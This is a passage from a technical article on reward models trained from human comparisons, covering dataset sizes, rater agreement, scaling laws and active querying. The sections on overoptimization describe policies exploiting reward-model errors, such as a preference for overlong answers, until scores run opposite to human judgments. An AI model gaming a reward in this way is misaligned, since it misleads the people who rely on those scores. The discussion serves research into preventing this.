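Askell and colleagues had a similar problem. When they trained only on the public comparisons in the extra stage, the model learned faster at first but later fell behind one that had skipped the stage. The stage helped reliably only when they also continued training the network to predict the next word in the better texts. They suggest that comparisons alone encourage trivial features such as length and word frequency, and that predicting words keeps the network using more meaningful ones.

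Reference answers can also introduce a shortcut. In an example from Dou and colleagues, the reference answer is that "strawberry" contains three r's. POLAR scored a reworded correct answer at −1.3, a correct answer that first spelled out the word at −6.5, and a wrong answer at −9.5. The ranking is correct, but under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two correct answers implies a 99% preference for the one that looks more like the reference.

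A reward model that stops using length as a shortcut can even look worse in tests. WorldPM relied less on length as it grew, but its predictions of subjective preferences stopped improving, partly because the crowdsourced and GPT-4 judgments in those tests were themselves sensitive to length and formatting. After correcting for this, the 72-billion-weight model scored higher than the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but training on more forum votes still brought no steady gain. The correction made little difference on comparisons by trained annotators who followed detailed guidelines. Wang and colleagues conclude that for subjective qualities, better annotation matters more than further pretraining on votes.

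## Why general assistants were trained on more comparisons, not fewer

Ziegler and colleagues taught GPT-2 a writing style with 5,000 labels or fewer, because pretraining had already supplied features for qualities like cheerfulness. The companies that built general assistants collected far more, even though larger models trained on more text should have needed fewer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports about 65,000 comparisons for one task, summarising Reddit posts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports about 162,000 for a chatbot at Anthropic. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million.

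Not every later dataset was larger. The chip company NVIDIA has released two much smaller ones, described by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The published numbers also count different things:

| Year | Who collected the data | Number | What it counts | Labellers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | Pairs of summaries, usually judged once | At least 21 | Summarising Reddit posts |
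| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues, for InstructGPT | 33,207 | Prompts, each with four to nine ranked answers | About 40 | Ten categories of request |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 | Pairs of replies, about four per conversation | About 20 people supplied most of the data | Any task in text, and attempts to provoke harmful replies |
| 2023 | Meta, for *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | Pairs of replies | Number not given | Open conversation, judged for helpfulness or safety |
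| 2024 | Wang and colleagues, for HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 | Pairs, with three to five raters for most | About 1,000 | General requests in English, without code |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues, for HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | Pairs, with three to five raters each | Over 6,400 | General requests, science, 14 programming languages and 13 other languages |

The InstructGPT figure is the hardest to convert to comparisons because labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Four ranked answers give six pairs and nine give 36, so 33,207 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent. Four answers can be ordered in only 24 ways, so ranking them gives at most log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits, compared with up to six bits from six independent pairs. Ranking nine answers gives at most 18.5 bits, compared with up to 36. When Ouyang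 and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt at the same time.

NVIDIA's figure of 40,476 pairs includes ties, which the researchers left out of training, while its figure of 7,118 for the earlier dataset does not. With ties, the earlier dataset has 9,125 pairs.

### Comparisons per task

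Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons to train an Atari reward model, which had to score behavior in only one game. InstructGPT's reward model had to score responses to whatever OpenAI's customers typed. The table estimates how many of that model's 33,207 training prompts fell into some of the ten categories, using the shares that Ouyang and colleagues report for customers' prompts.

| Category | Share | Prompts | Pairs, at six to 36 per prompt |
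|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% | 15,100 | 91,000 to 545,000 |
| Open questions | 12.4% | 4,100 | 25,000 to 148,000 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 3,700 | 22,000 to 134,000 |
| Chat | 8.4% | 2,800 | 17,000 to 100,000 |
| Summarising | 4.2% | 1,400 | 8,400 to 50,000 |
| Extracting information | 1.9% | 630 | 3,800 to 23,000 |

The average category got about 3,300 prompts, and only text generation got more than 5,500. A ranking carries more information than a single comparison, but the 630 rankings for extraction carry at most 2,900 to 11,700 bits, and the 5,500 Atari comparisons carry at most 5,500. The two amounts of feedback are therefore similar.

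A category is also much broader than a game. "Generation" covered stories, essays, outlines and anything else a customer wanted written, and the training prompts came from roughly 5,000 customers. If the category contained a hundred kinds of writing, each would have had about 150 prompts on average. Even if every InstructGPT ranking had nine answers, the summarising category had fewer comparison pairs than Stiennon and colleagues had collected for Reddit posts alone.

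Pretraining reduced the number of comparisons needed per task, and developers responded by covering more tasks. This works because a comparison on one task can help with another. The larger of two reward models trained on Reddit summaries agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, which it had never trained on. That is nearly as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). InstructGPT also learned to follow some instructions in French and other languages, although over 96% of its training data was in English.

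Reward models transfer poorly between tasks that call for opposite judgments. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at recognising harmless replies, and the reverse was also true. A helpful answer to a question about robbing a bank is a harmful one, so training on 100,000 helpfulness comparisons can lead a model to prefer harmful replies. Training on both kinds of comparison fixed this, and larger models performed better on the mixture. Meta instead trained two separate reward models. Both approaches required comparisons for each quality.

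### Comparisons go out of date

In Pong, a reward model trained only on a beginner's play failed once the agent improved. Reward models for assistants have the same problem on a larger scale. Meta collected comparisons of replies from the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat in weekly batches, because the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on text unlike its training data. Meta trained five successive versions of the chatbot this way.

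Bai and colleagues also updated their chatbot about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons on the new versions. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting chatbot, and an experiment with datasets of equal size also supported the conclusion that fresh data helped. However, the crowdworkers probably got better during the project, which complicates this conclusion.

Lambert reports that developers generally want comparisons on text from their own current family of models. A company that starts a new family has a reason to buy new comparisons, so total spending on labels grows with the number of models. But old comparisons keep some value. Meta started with about 1.5 million public comparisons, many of them votes on Stack Exchange, and kept them in its training data because they did no visible harm.

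Later comparisons are also harder to make. As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators more often marked the better reply as only "negligibly better" or said they were unsure. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they saw a significant difference, but on only 54.7% of the pairs where they saw a negligible one or were unsure, which is barely above chance. To keep improving its chatbot at the same rate, a team may need to collect more comparisons for each step.

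### What disagreement costs

People often disagree about which of two texts is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 73% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. In the summary project, labellers agreed on 72%. Even the researchers there agreed with each other only 73% of the time, although this rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63%.

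A simple model gives an idea of the cost. Suppose each pair has a right answer and every rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e², and e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

At 72% agreement, the error rate e is about 0.17. By the formula used earlier for Atari raters, each answer then carries at most 0.35 bits, so it takes about three answers to provide as much information as one from a rater who never errs. At 63% agreement, e is 0.25 and it takes about five answers.

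Stiennon and colleagues took the majority view of three labellers on pairs that several people had judged. This raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, compared with the 78% this model predicts.

Three answers on one pair, reduced to a majority vote, carry at most 0.62 bits of information, while one answer on each of three different pairs gives up to 1.04 bits in total. This favours judging each pair once, as OpenAI mostly did in both projects. A reward model can then average out the mistakes itself. On a sample of 320 pairs, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' answers.

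*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) deliberately reversed labels in four public datasets. With 30% of the labels reversed, reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. They still usually picked the right answer, but with predicted probabilities much closer to one half. Accuracy does not measure this loss of confidence.

All this assumes that raters' errors are random. If raters share a bias, such as the preference for copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summarization work, more answers only reinforce it. Some pairs may also have no right answer. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives the example of two summaries that split 22 annotators 11 to 11.

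### Why the extra labels were worth buying

On Atari, the labels for one run cost more than the computing. For InstructGPT, most of the cost was pretraining. The final reinforcement learning used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues put the whole cost of data collection and training runs at a fraction of GPT-3's. Labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A company that could improve its models this much with feedback had little reason to economise on labels.

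Meta's reward models were still improving with each batch of comparisons when collection stopped. Such gains get expensive, since each doubling of the data in the summary project added only about one percentage point of accuracy. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per pair, Meta's comparisons would have cost about $1.8 million. The actual cost could well be higher, because annotators also had to write the prompts and read conversations that averaged almost four turns. For a product with many users, a small improvement can justify that cost.

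Meta also moved annotation effort from demonstrations to comparisons after its researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found that the chatbot's answers were often as good as the ones annotators had written. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540.

### Fewer pairs, judged more carefully

Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful, and checked their writing rather than their labels. They hoped that variety and "the 'wisdom of the crowd'" would make their data as useful as a smaller dataset with closer checks. Two years later, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built such a dataset in *HelpSteer2*. At least three people rated each answer on five scales, such as helpfulness and correctness. Reviewers then removed unreliable raters, as well as answers whose ratings differed widely.

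The researchers then trained the same language model, Llama 3 70B, separately on this dataset and on three older ones. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known. The last column shows results on a separate group of older preference tests.

| Training data | RewardBench, June 2024 | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 10,000 pairs | 88.8% | 66.5% |
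| Open Assistant, by volunteers | 79.1% | 66.7% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 73.9% | 68.8% |
| The first HelpSteer, one rater per answer | 66.1% | 67.7% |

A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 15 points higher than one trained on a dataset more than ten times as large, but careful rating was probably only part of the reason. HelpSteer2's answers also came from newer and stronger models, and its ratings contain more information than a choice between two answers. On the older tests, Anthropic's data gave the best results, so the data's relevance to the test matters too.

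HelpSteer2 also reduced human work by much less than it reduced the number of pairs. It keeps three people's ratings for each of 21,362 answers, or about 64,000 ratings, and the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of everything they collected. They therefore collected roughly 128,000 ratings, each on five scales. Anthropic's dataset took about 160,000 choices, so HelpSteer2 may not have taken much less work.

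For HelpSteer2-Preference, raters also compared the answers directly. Their raw agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Keeping the three closest opinions and dropping pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner raised it to 0.88. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing disagreement raises any measure of agreement. The filtering also removes hard cases. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward models worse, and that even low-confidence labels were better than none. But they trained and monitored their labellers closely, so their labels may have needed less filtering.

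Wang and colleagues used the 7,118 remaining pairs and the earlier ratings to train a reward model that scored 94.1% on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models as of October 2024. They started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as a chatbot, because it worked better than the version that was only pretrained. Training it on the HelpSteer2 ratings alone gave 92.4%, compared with 88.8% for the older Llama 3. A good part of the progress therefore came from the starting model, including whatever feedback Meta had paid for.

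The benchmark also had weaknesses. In some of its mathematics problems, the right and wrong answers were formatted differently, so a reward model could tell them apart without doing any mathematics. On RM-Bench, a harder test, the model that had scored 94.1% scored only 70.7%.

Results from May 2025 show that a small dataset can look much better or worse depending on the test. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, then used two of them to train a chatbot. Before this training, the chatbot scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests.

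| Training data | Pairs, with ties | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Chatbot on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| English: general, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% | – |

On RM-Bench, a reward model trained on a fifth of the data scored higher than one trained on all of it. But the larger English part produced a much better chatbot. This may partly reflect a bias toward long answers in how the chatbots were judged. The English reward model had the same bias. When a short correct answer was paired with a longer wrong one, its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the accuracy of the smaller dataset's model fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Still, reward models are meant for training policies, and the smallest dataset produced the worst policy.

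Shen and colleagues also found that the match between data and task mattered more than dataset size. Training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. But each dataset had its strengths, and Anthropic's gave the best results on reasoning. This is an argument for training a general assistant on many small, well-made datasets, which together can still add up to a large one.

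### What companies disclose

Most companies publish little about their data. Meta gave a total for Llama 2, but for Llama 3 it reported only a combined total of 10 million demonstrations and preferences, as Wang and colleagues point out. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases. Default contract terms are one obstacle, since they often prohibit buyers from publishing what they make with the data.

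Information about prices comes mainly from people who have bought such data. Lambert describes spending hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars in total, and thinks millions were probably spent on data that was never used in a final model. Labelling companies schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a team that falls behind can't simply postpone delivery. It may have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts.

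The balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is also unknown, according to Lambert. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest models. This suggests that human work remains valuable, but that work may not consist of comparisons, since developers now also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

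## How much each further comparison adds

Meta's reward models were still improving after more than a million comparisons, but that doesn't show how much each further comparison helped. Theorists have derived limits for simplified cases, and several teams have measured the gains directly. Returns diminish in nearly all of this work, though how quickly depends a good deal on what the researchers measured.

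### A reward with known features

Suppose a pretrained network supplies d fixed features for every answer, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The comparisons then only have to determine d weights. For this case, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that with n comparisons and probability at least 1 − δ,

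error ≤ C·√((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

The error is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted gap between two answers' scores, over the pairs that people compared. C is a constant. γ gets smaller as the range of possible scores widens, because a comparison with a nearly certain result provides little information. For a given task, the error therefore shrinks roughly as √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, √(d/n) is 0.91 for 5,000 comparisons, 0.20 for 100,000 and 0.06 for a million.

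Taken literally, the formula means bigger networks need more feedback. The largest GPT-3 has 12,288 features, according to Liu and colleagues, so it would need three times as many comparisons as LLaMA 7B for the same guarantee. In practice, larger reward models usually do better on the same data. The bound covers the worst case, in which any combination of features might matter, but Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually occupy only a small part of the available space. Their analysis also keeps the features fixed, while developers normally let them change during training.

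A reward model with a small error on the compared pairs can still lead to a poor policy. If the two answers in every pair were equally long, no number of comparisons could determine the weight on length. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that the compared pairs differ in the features that matter for the best policy's answers, a condition called coverage. When coverage is poor, their upper limit on how far a trained policy falls short of the best one becomes very loose.

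Even with coverage, training a policy directly on the fitted scores can fail. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which such a policy falls short by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons there are. An answer people have rarely compared can get a high score by luck, and the policy then chooses it for that score. They address this with pessimism, lowering an answer's score when the comparisons leave it uncertain. The shortfall then shrinks as √(d/n), and they prove that no method can beat that rate in the worst case. They see the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a rough form of pessimism.

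They also prove that, with a large set of rankings, fitting the model to the probability of each whole ranking yields a more accurate reward than splitting the rankings into pairs, which loses some of the information. OpenAI split its rankings into pairs for InstructGPT.

### Doubling the data or the model

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion weights, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons is three doublings, so it added about 3.3 points. Labellers often disagree, so no model can predict all their choices, which makes this gain better than it sounds. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-weight model approached the accuracy of a single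 person.

Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of their reward models on comparisons for helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of weights and D the number of comparisons. They don't state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the data adds about 1.0 point and doubling the model about 0.5. With base 10, both gains are less than half as large. Either way, a doubling of the data was worth about twice as much as a doubling of the model, the reverse of what Stiennon and colleagues had found. When Bai and colleagues trained on the summary comparisons instead, accuracy changed so sharply between models with a few hundred million weights and those with a few billion that no simple formula fitted. The choice between buying labels and buying a bigger model therefore seems to have no general answer.

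How much each further comparison adds also depends on which mistakes matter. In the WorldPM experiments, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers, then tested them on answers with planted flaws, such as factual errors or irrelevance. The loss on these tests fell as a power law at every model size, so each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same percentage. On tests with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code, larger models improved steadily on more of the tests than smaller ones did. As before, tests of subjective preferences showed no trend.

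The training loss of the largest WorldPM model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of a more general representation of preferences, but a single drop in one run is weak evidence for that.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that more data and more varied data both improve reward models. They also found that RLHF as a whole gains less from additional compute than pretraining does.

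### Almost nothing below 2,000 comparisons

Measuring small differences in quality takes many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting them by using a gold reward model, an InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion weights whose scores counted as the truth. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it labelled the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They could measure the true quality of any policy by scoring its answers with the gold model.

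With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that point all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

One possible explanation was that small datasets gave the models too few training steps. Gao and colleagues tested this by training on the same comparisons four times. This did not change the true quality of the resulting answers, whereas a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

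The figure of 2,000 may be specific to this experiment. Surprisingly, larger models didn't pass the threshold much sooner, which Gao and colleagues say contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

### How too little data becomes overoptimization

A reward model trained on few comparisons gives imprecise scores, which do more damage the harder a policy is trained to maximize them. Gao and colleagues measured how hard a policy had been trained using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, between the trained policy and the starting one. K is the average of ln(π/ρ) over the trained policy's answers, where π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained and starting policies give to an answer. It is 0 for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy moves away from the starting one.

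The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the starting policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Here K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a drift of 5.9. Gao and colleagues found that the true gain R from this procedure follows

R = α√K − βK.

The first term is the improvement, and the second is the growing damage. The gain peaks at K = (α/2β)², where it equals α²/4β. Halving β would double the best achievable gain and let the policy drift four times as far before its answers started getting worse. More comparisons raised true quality and reduced overoptimization, but α and β didn't change regularly enough with the amount of data for Gao and colleagues to find a formula for the relationship.

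Part of the damage is a selection effect. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing the output with the highest score selects for errors that raise the score as much as for quality, so on average only half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. With fewer comparisons the errors are larger, and that fraction is smaller.

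This effect alone would never make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For instance, a reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of quality still favours longer answers when they are far too long. Zhu and colleagues' coverage assumption rules out this kind of gap in the comparisons.

Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human judges. They trained policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and had labellers compare the summaries with ones written by people. The summaries improved with light training but got worse with heavy training, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences.

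Bai and colleagues found a cheaper way to detect the problem. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and trained policies against only one of them. At first both reward models gave the policies similar scores. Later the one used for training gave higher scores, a sign that the policies were exploiting errors specific to that half of the data. The test misses any error that both reward models share.

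Training several reward models on a fixed set of comparisons can get more from the same data. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They used the lowest of the five scores, or lowered the average score where the five disagreed, which is a practical form of pessimism. In best-of-n sampling, true quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. These gains were in addition to those from larger datasets.

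### The square root of a logarithm

The bound by Zhu and colleagues describes how closely comparisons determine a reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied the most that M comparisons can improve a policy. They found that this maximum gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where K is the permitted drift from the starting policy.

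They imagine a large pool of possible answers whose rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy picks a relevant answer without knowing anything about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. If Δ is the average amount by which a trained policy beats μ, then

Δ ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

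The limit from K holds even with unlimited data. To beat the average by Δ, the policy has to favour answers from the upper tail of the distribution, and the further out these lie, the more rarely the starting policy would have given them. Aouad and colleagues show that for every positive number t,

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This matches the √K growth that Gao and colleagues measured before overoptimization set in.

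The limit from M holds however far the policy drifts. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Even if they revealed the exact reward of every answer they involved, the policy could do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. This average rises very slowly with N, from about 1.5σ above the mean for ten draws to 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000.

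Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers uses all M comparisons, so a million comparisons cover about 1,414 answers. If the labels are correct, they rank these answers completely, and the policy can pick the highest-ranked one that is relevant to the prompt. Ranking √(2M) answers instead of 2M roughly halves the logarithm, so the achievable gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit when p is fixed and M and K are large. If the labels are noisy, ranking the answers by the share of comparisons they win gives the same growth, because the errors average out as the number of answers increases.

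### What a thousand times more data buys

p measures how far comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. At p = 1, every answer that people have compared is a candidate for every prompt, while at p = 0.001 only one in a thousand is a candidate for a given prompt. The table gives the limit set by the data alone and, for p = 1, the drift at which the two limits meet.

| Comparisons | Limit on the gain, p = 1 | Limit on the gain, p = 0.001 | Matching drift K, p = 1 |
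|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 1.5σ | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 2.5σ | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 3.3σ | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 3.9σ | 14.5 |

With p near 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by a factor of only about 1.4. At the $1.30 per pair that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, the cost would rise from $1,300 to $1.3 million. The permitted drift also has to grow, roughly as the logarithm of pM. A smaller drift wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

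When p is 0.001, the same thousandfold increase raises the limit by a factor of 2.6. This may partly explain why developers of general assistants kept buying comparisons, since feedback on a poem does little for a question about tax. The limit depends on M and p only through their product, so making each comparison relevant to ten times as many prompts has the same effect on it as collecting ten times as many comparisons. Pretraining plausibly helps by raising p, though Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylized quantity and don't estimate it for a real model.

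### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on labels from a gold reward model with 70 billion weights. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, had a language model write 600 answers to each, and split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs. They varied the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons for each.

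They tested the reward models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each reward model, they tried best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, where drift reaches about 8, and recorded the highest true gain at any n. A developer without a gold model wouldn't know which n gives the highest gain, so the results show what the data could support rather than what a developer would get in practice.

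The main test used ten versions of the smallest reward model, trained on different amounts of data. Aouad and colleagues fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the ten peaks. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for.

| Form of growth | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

This clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M but doesn't distinguish √(log M) from log M. The evidence for the square root comes from the two larger reward models, which √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M did when the labels were correct, with R² values of 0.970 to 0.989. Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n sampling with a method that gives higher-scoring answers more weight, an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty.

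Aouad and colleagues did the noisy-label runs for the two smaller reward models. They drew each label at random using Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The square-root form still fitted well, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963, but log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest reward model. The researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons for the errors to average out and the predicted growth to show clearly.

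The factor of 1.4 comes from the theory, not these curves. Each fitted curve includes a free constant a, so the measured gain can grow by a different factor even if the curve's shape is exactly right. The good fit down to 600 comparisons also suggests that these newer models had no threshold near 2,000, because a flat stretch at the start would probably have made the fit poor.

### Where the law may not hold

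In the proof, whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the answers' rewards or about which answers future prompts will need. The law therefore doesn't cover systems that use the results of earlier comparisons to choose the next one.

The proof also assumes that rewards are normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues checked four prompts and found that the gold scores were skewed, with a longer tail of bad answers than good ones, but the law still fit the overall results. If a few rare answers were far better than the rest, as may happen with hard research problems, many more comparisons could be worthwhile than the law implies.

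A model produced all the labels in the experiments. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work. Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and that a gold model leaves this out.

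## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

In active querying, software uses the answers collected so far to choose which pair a person should judge next. The square-root law for further comparisons does not cover this method. Most comparisons add little, so software that could identify the useful ones in advance might need far fewer.

### What an answer is worth

An answer has value if it leads to a better policy. Let V(D) be the expected true quality of a policy trained on the comparisons D, and let P₁ and P₂ be the current probabilities that the rater picks the first or the second option. The expected value of the information in the answer is then

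P₁·V(D plus "first is better") + P₂·V(D plus "second is better") − V(D).

By this measure, a question can have a very uncertain answer and still have no value, for instance if both clips show behaviour that no trained policy would repeat.

Calculating the expected value of information exactly would mean training a new reward model and policy for each possible result of each comparison. Sixteen chatbot responses to one prompt form 120 pairs, and either response in a pair could be preferred, so choosing a single comparison would take 240 training runs. True quality is also unknown, because the comparisons are supposed to reveal it, so the software would have to average over every reward function that fits the data so far. Christiano and colleagues named the expected value of information as the ideal in 2017 and left it to future work.

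### Entropy and disagreement

Practical methods ask how uncertain the answer is, not how much it would improve the policy. One common measure is predictive entropy. If p is the predicted probability that the rater picks the first option, then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a reward model's prediction is 1 bit when p, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first option, is 0.5, and it falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The other common measure of uncertainty is disagreement, the variance of the predictions within an ensemble of reward models trained on the same task.

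The two measures can differ completely. Suppose three reward models predict the answers for two pairs:

| | Predictions | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Pair B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |

The two pairs have the same entropy, so choosing by entropy would rank them equally. For pair A, all three models predict 0.5, so an answer wouldn't favour any model, and the combined prediction would stay at 0.5 however many answers were collected. For pair B, the models make different predictions, so an answer is evidence about which is right. If the rater picks the first option, Bayes' rule changes the models' weights from a third each to 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60, and the combined prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.71. More answers can resolve the remaining uncertainty about pair B.

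The last column is the measure that Zhou and Biyik (2026) use in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. It is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The average entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew which model was right, so the difference is the expected number of bits that the answer reveals about the reward model. Unlike the ideal, this measure does not account for whether those bits matter to the policy.

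### The early record

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons of the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and it made results worse on some tasks. In the 2018 Atari experiments, it slowed training and gave no gain over choosing pairs at random. In PEBBLE, it helped only on the hardest task.

Experiments by Zhou and Biyik suggest that the choice of measure was part of the problem. They trained each reward model on 60 comparisons chosen from a pool of 150,000 pairs, across twelve tasks with simulated robots, robot hands and mazes. A scripted teacher answered the comparisons and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong. Information gain worked best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy.

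An ensemble of five networks clearly learned faster when its questions were chosen by information gain rather than at random. So did two of the four other methods. Zhou and Biyik's own method keeps a probability distribution over 200 directions in which the network's weights can vary, and updates it after each answer. Choosing questions by information gain helped this method only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). But even with random questions, it did as well as the others or better. How well a reward model learns from each answer seems to have mattered more here than which questions were asked.

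The measure of success was how well the reward models predicted new comparisons. Policies trained on the learned rewards were about equally good whichever method had produced the reward model.

### A hundred predictions for each pair

The largest reported saving in feedback comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a 9-billion-weight version of the language model Gemma that had already learned from demonstrations. They collected one choice between two answers for each of 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science.

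A reward model simulated the human choices. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers, converted the scores to a Bradley–Terry probability and used that probability to draw the choice at random, so it sometimes picked the lower-scored answer.

For each prompt, the policy wrote sixteen candidate answers. The reward model had a main output, which gave its best estimate of the score, and an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the same pretrained layers. Each member added two terms to the main score, one from a small network with fixed random weights and one from a network that learned from the choices. Training can correct for the random term on answers like those already compared, but on unfamiliar answers the random terms remain and the 100 predictions spread out. The whole ensemble added well under 5% to the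 number of weights, whereas the 2017 system trained three complete reward models.

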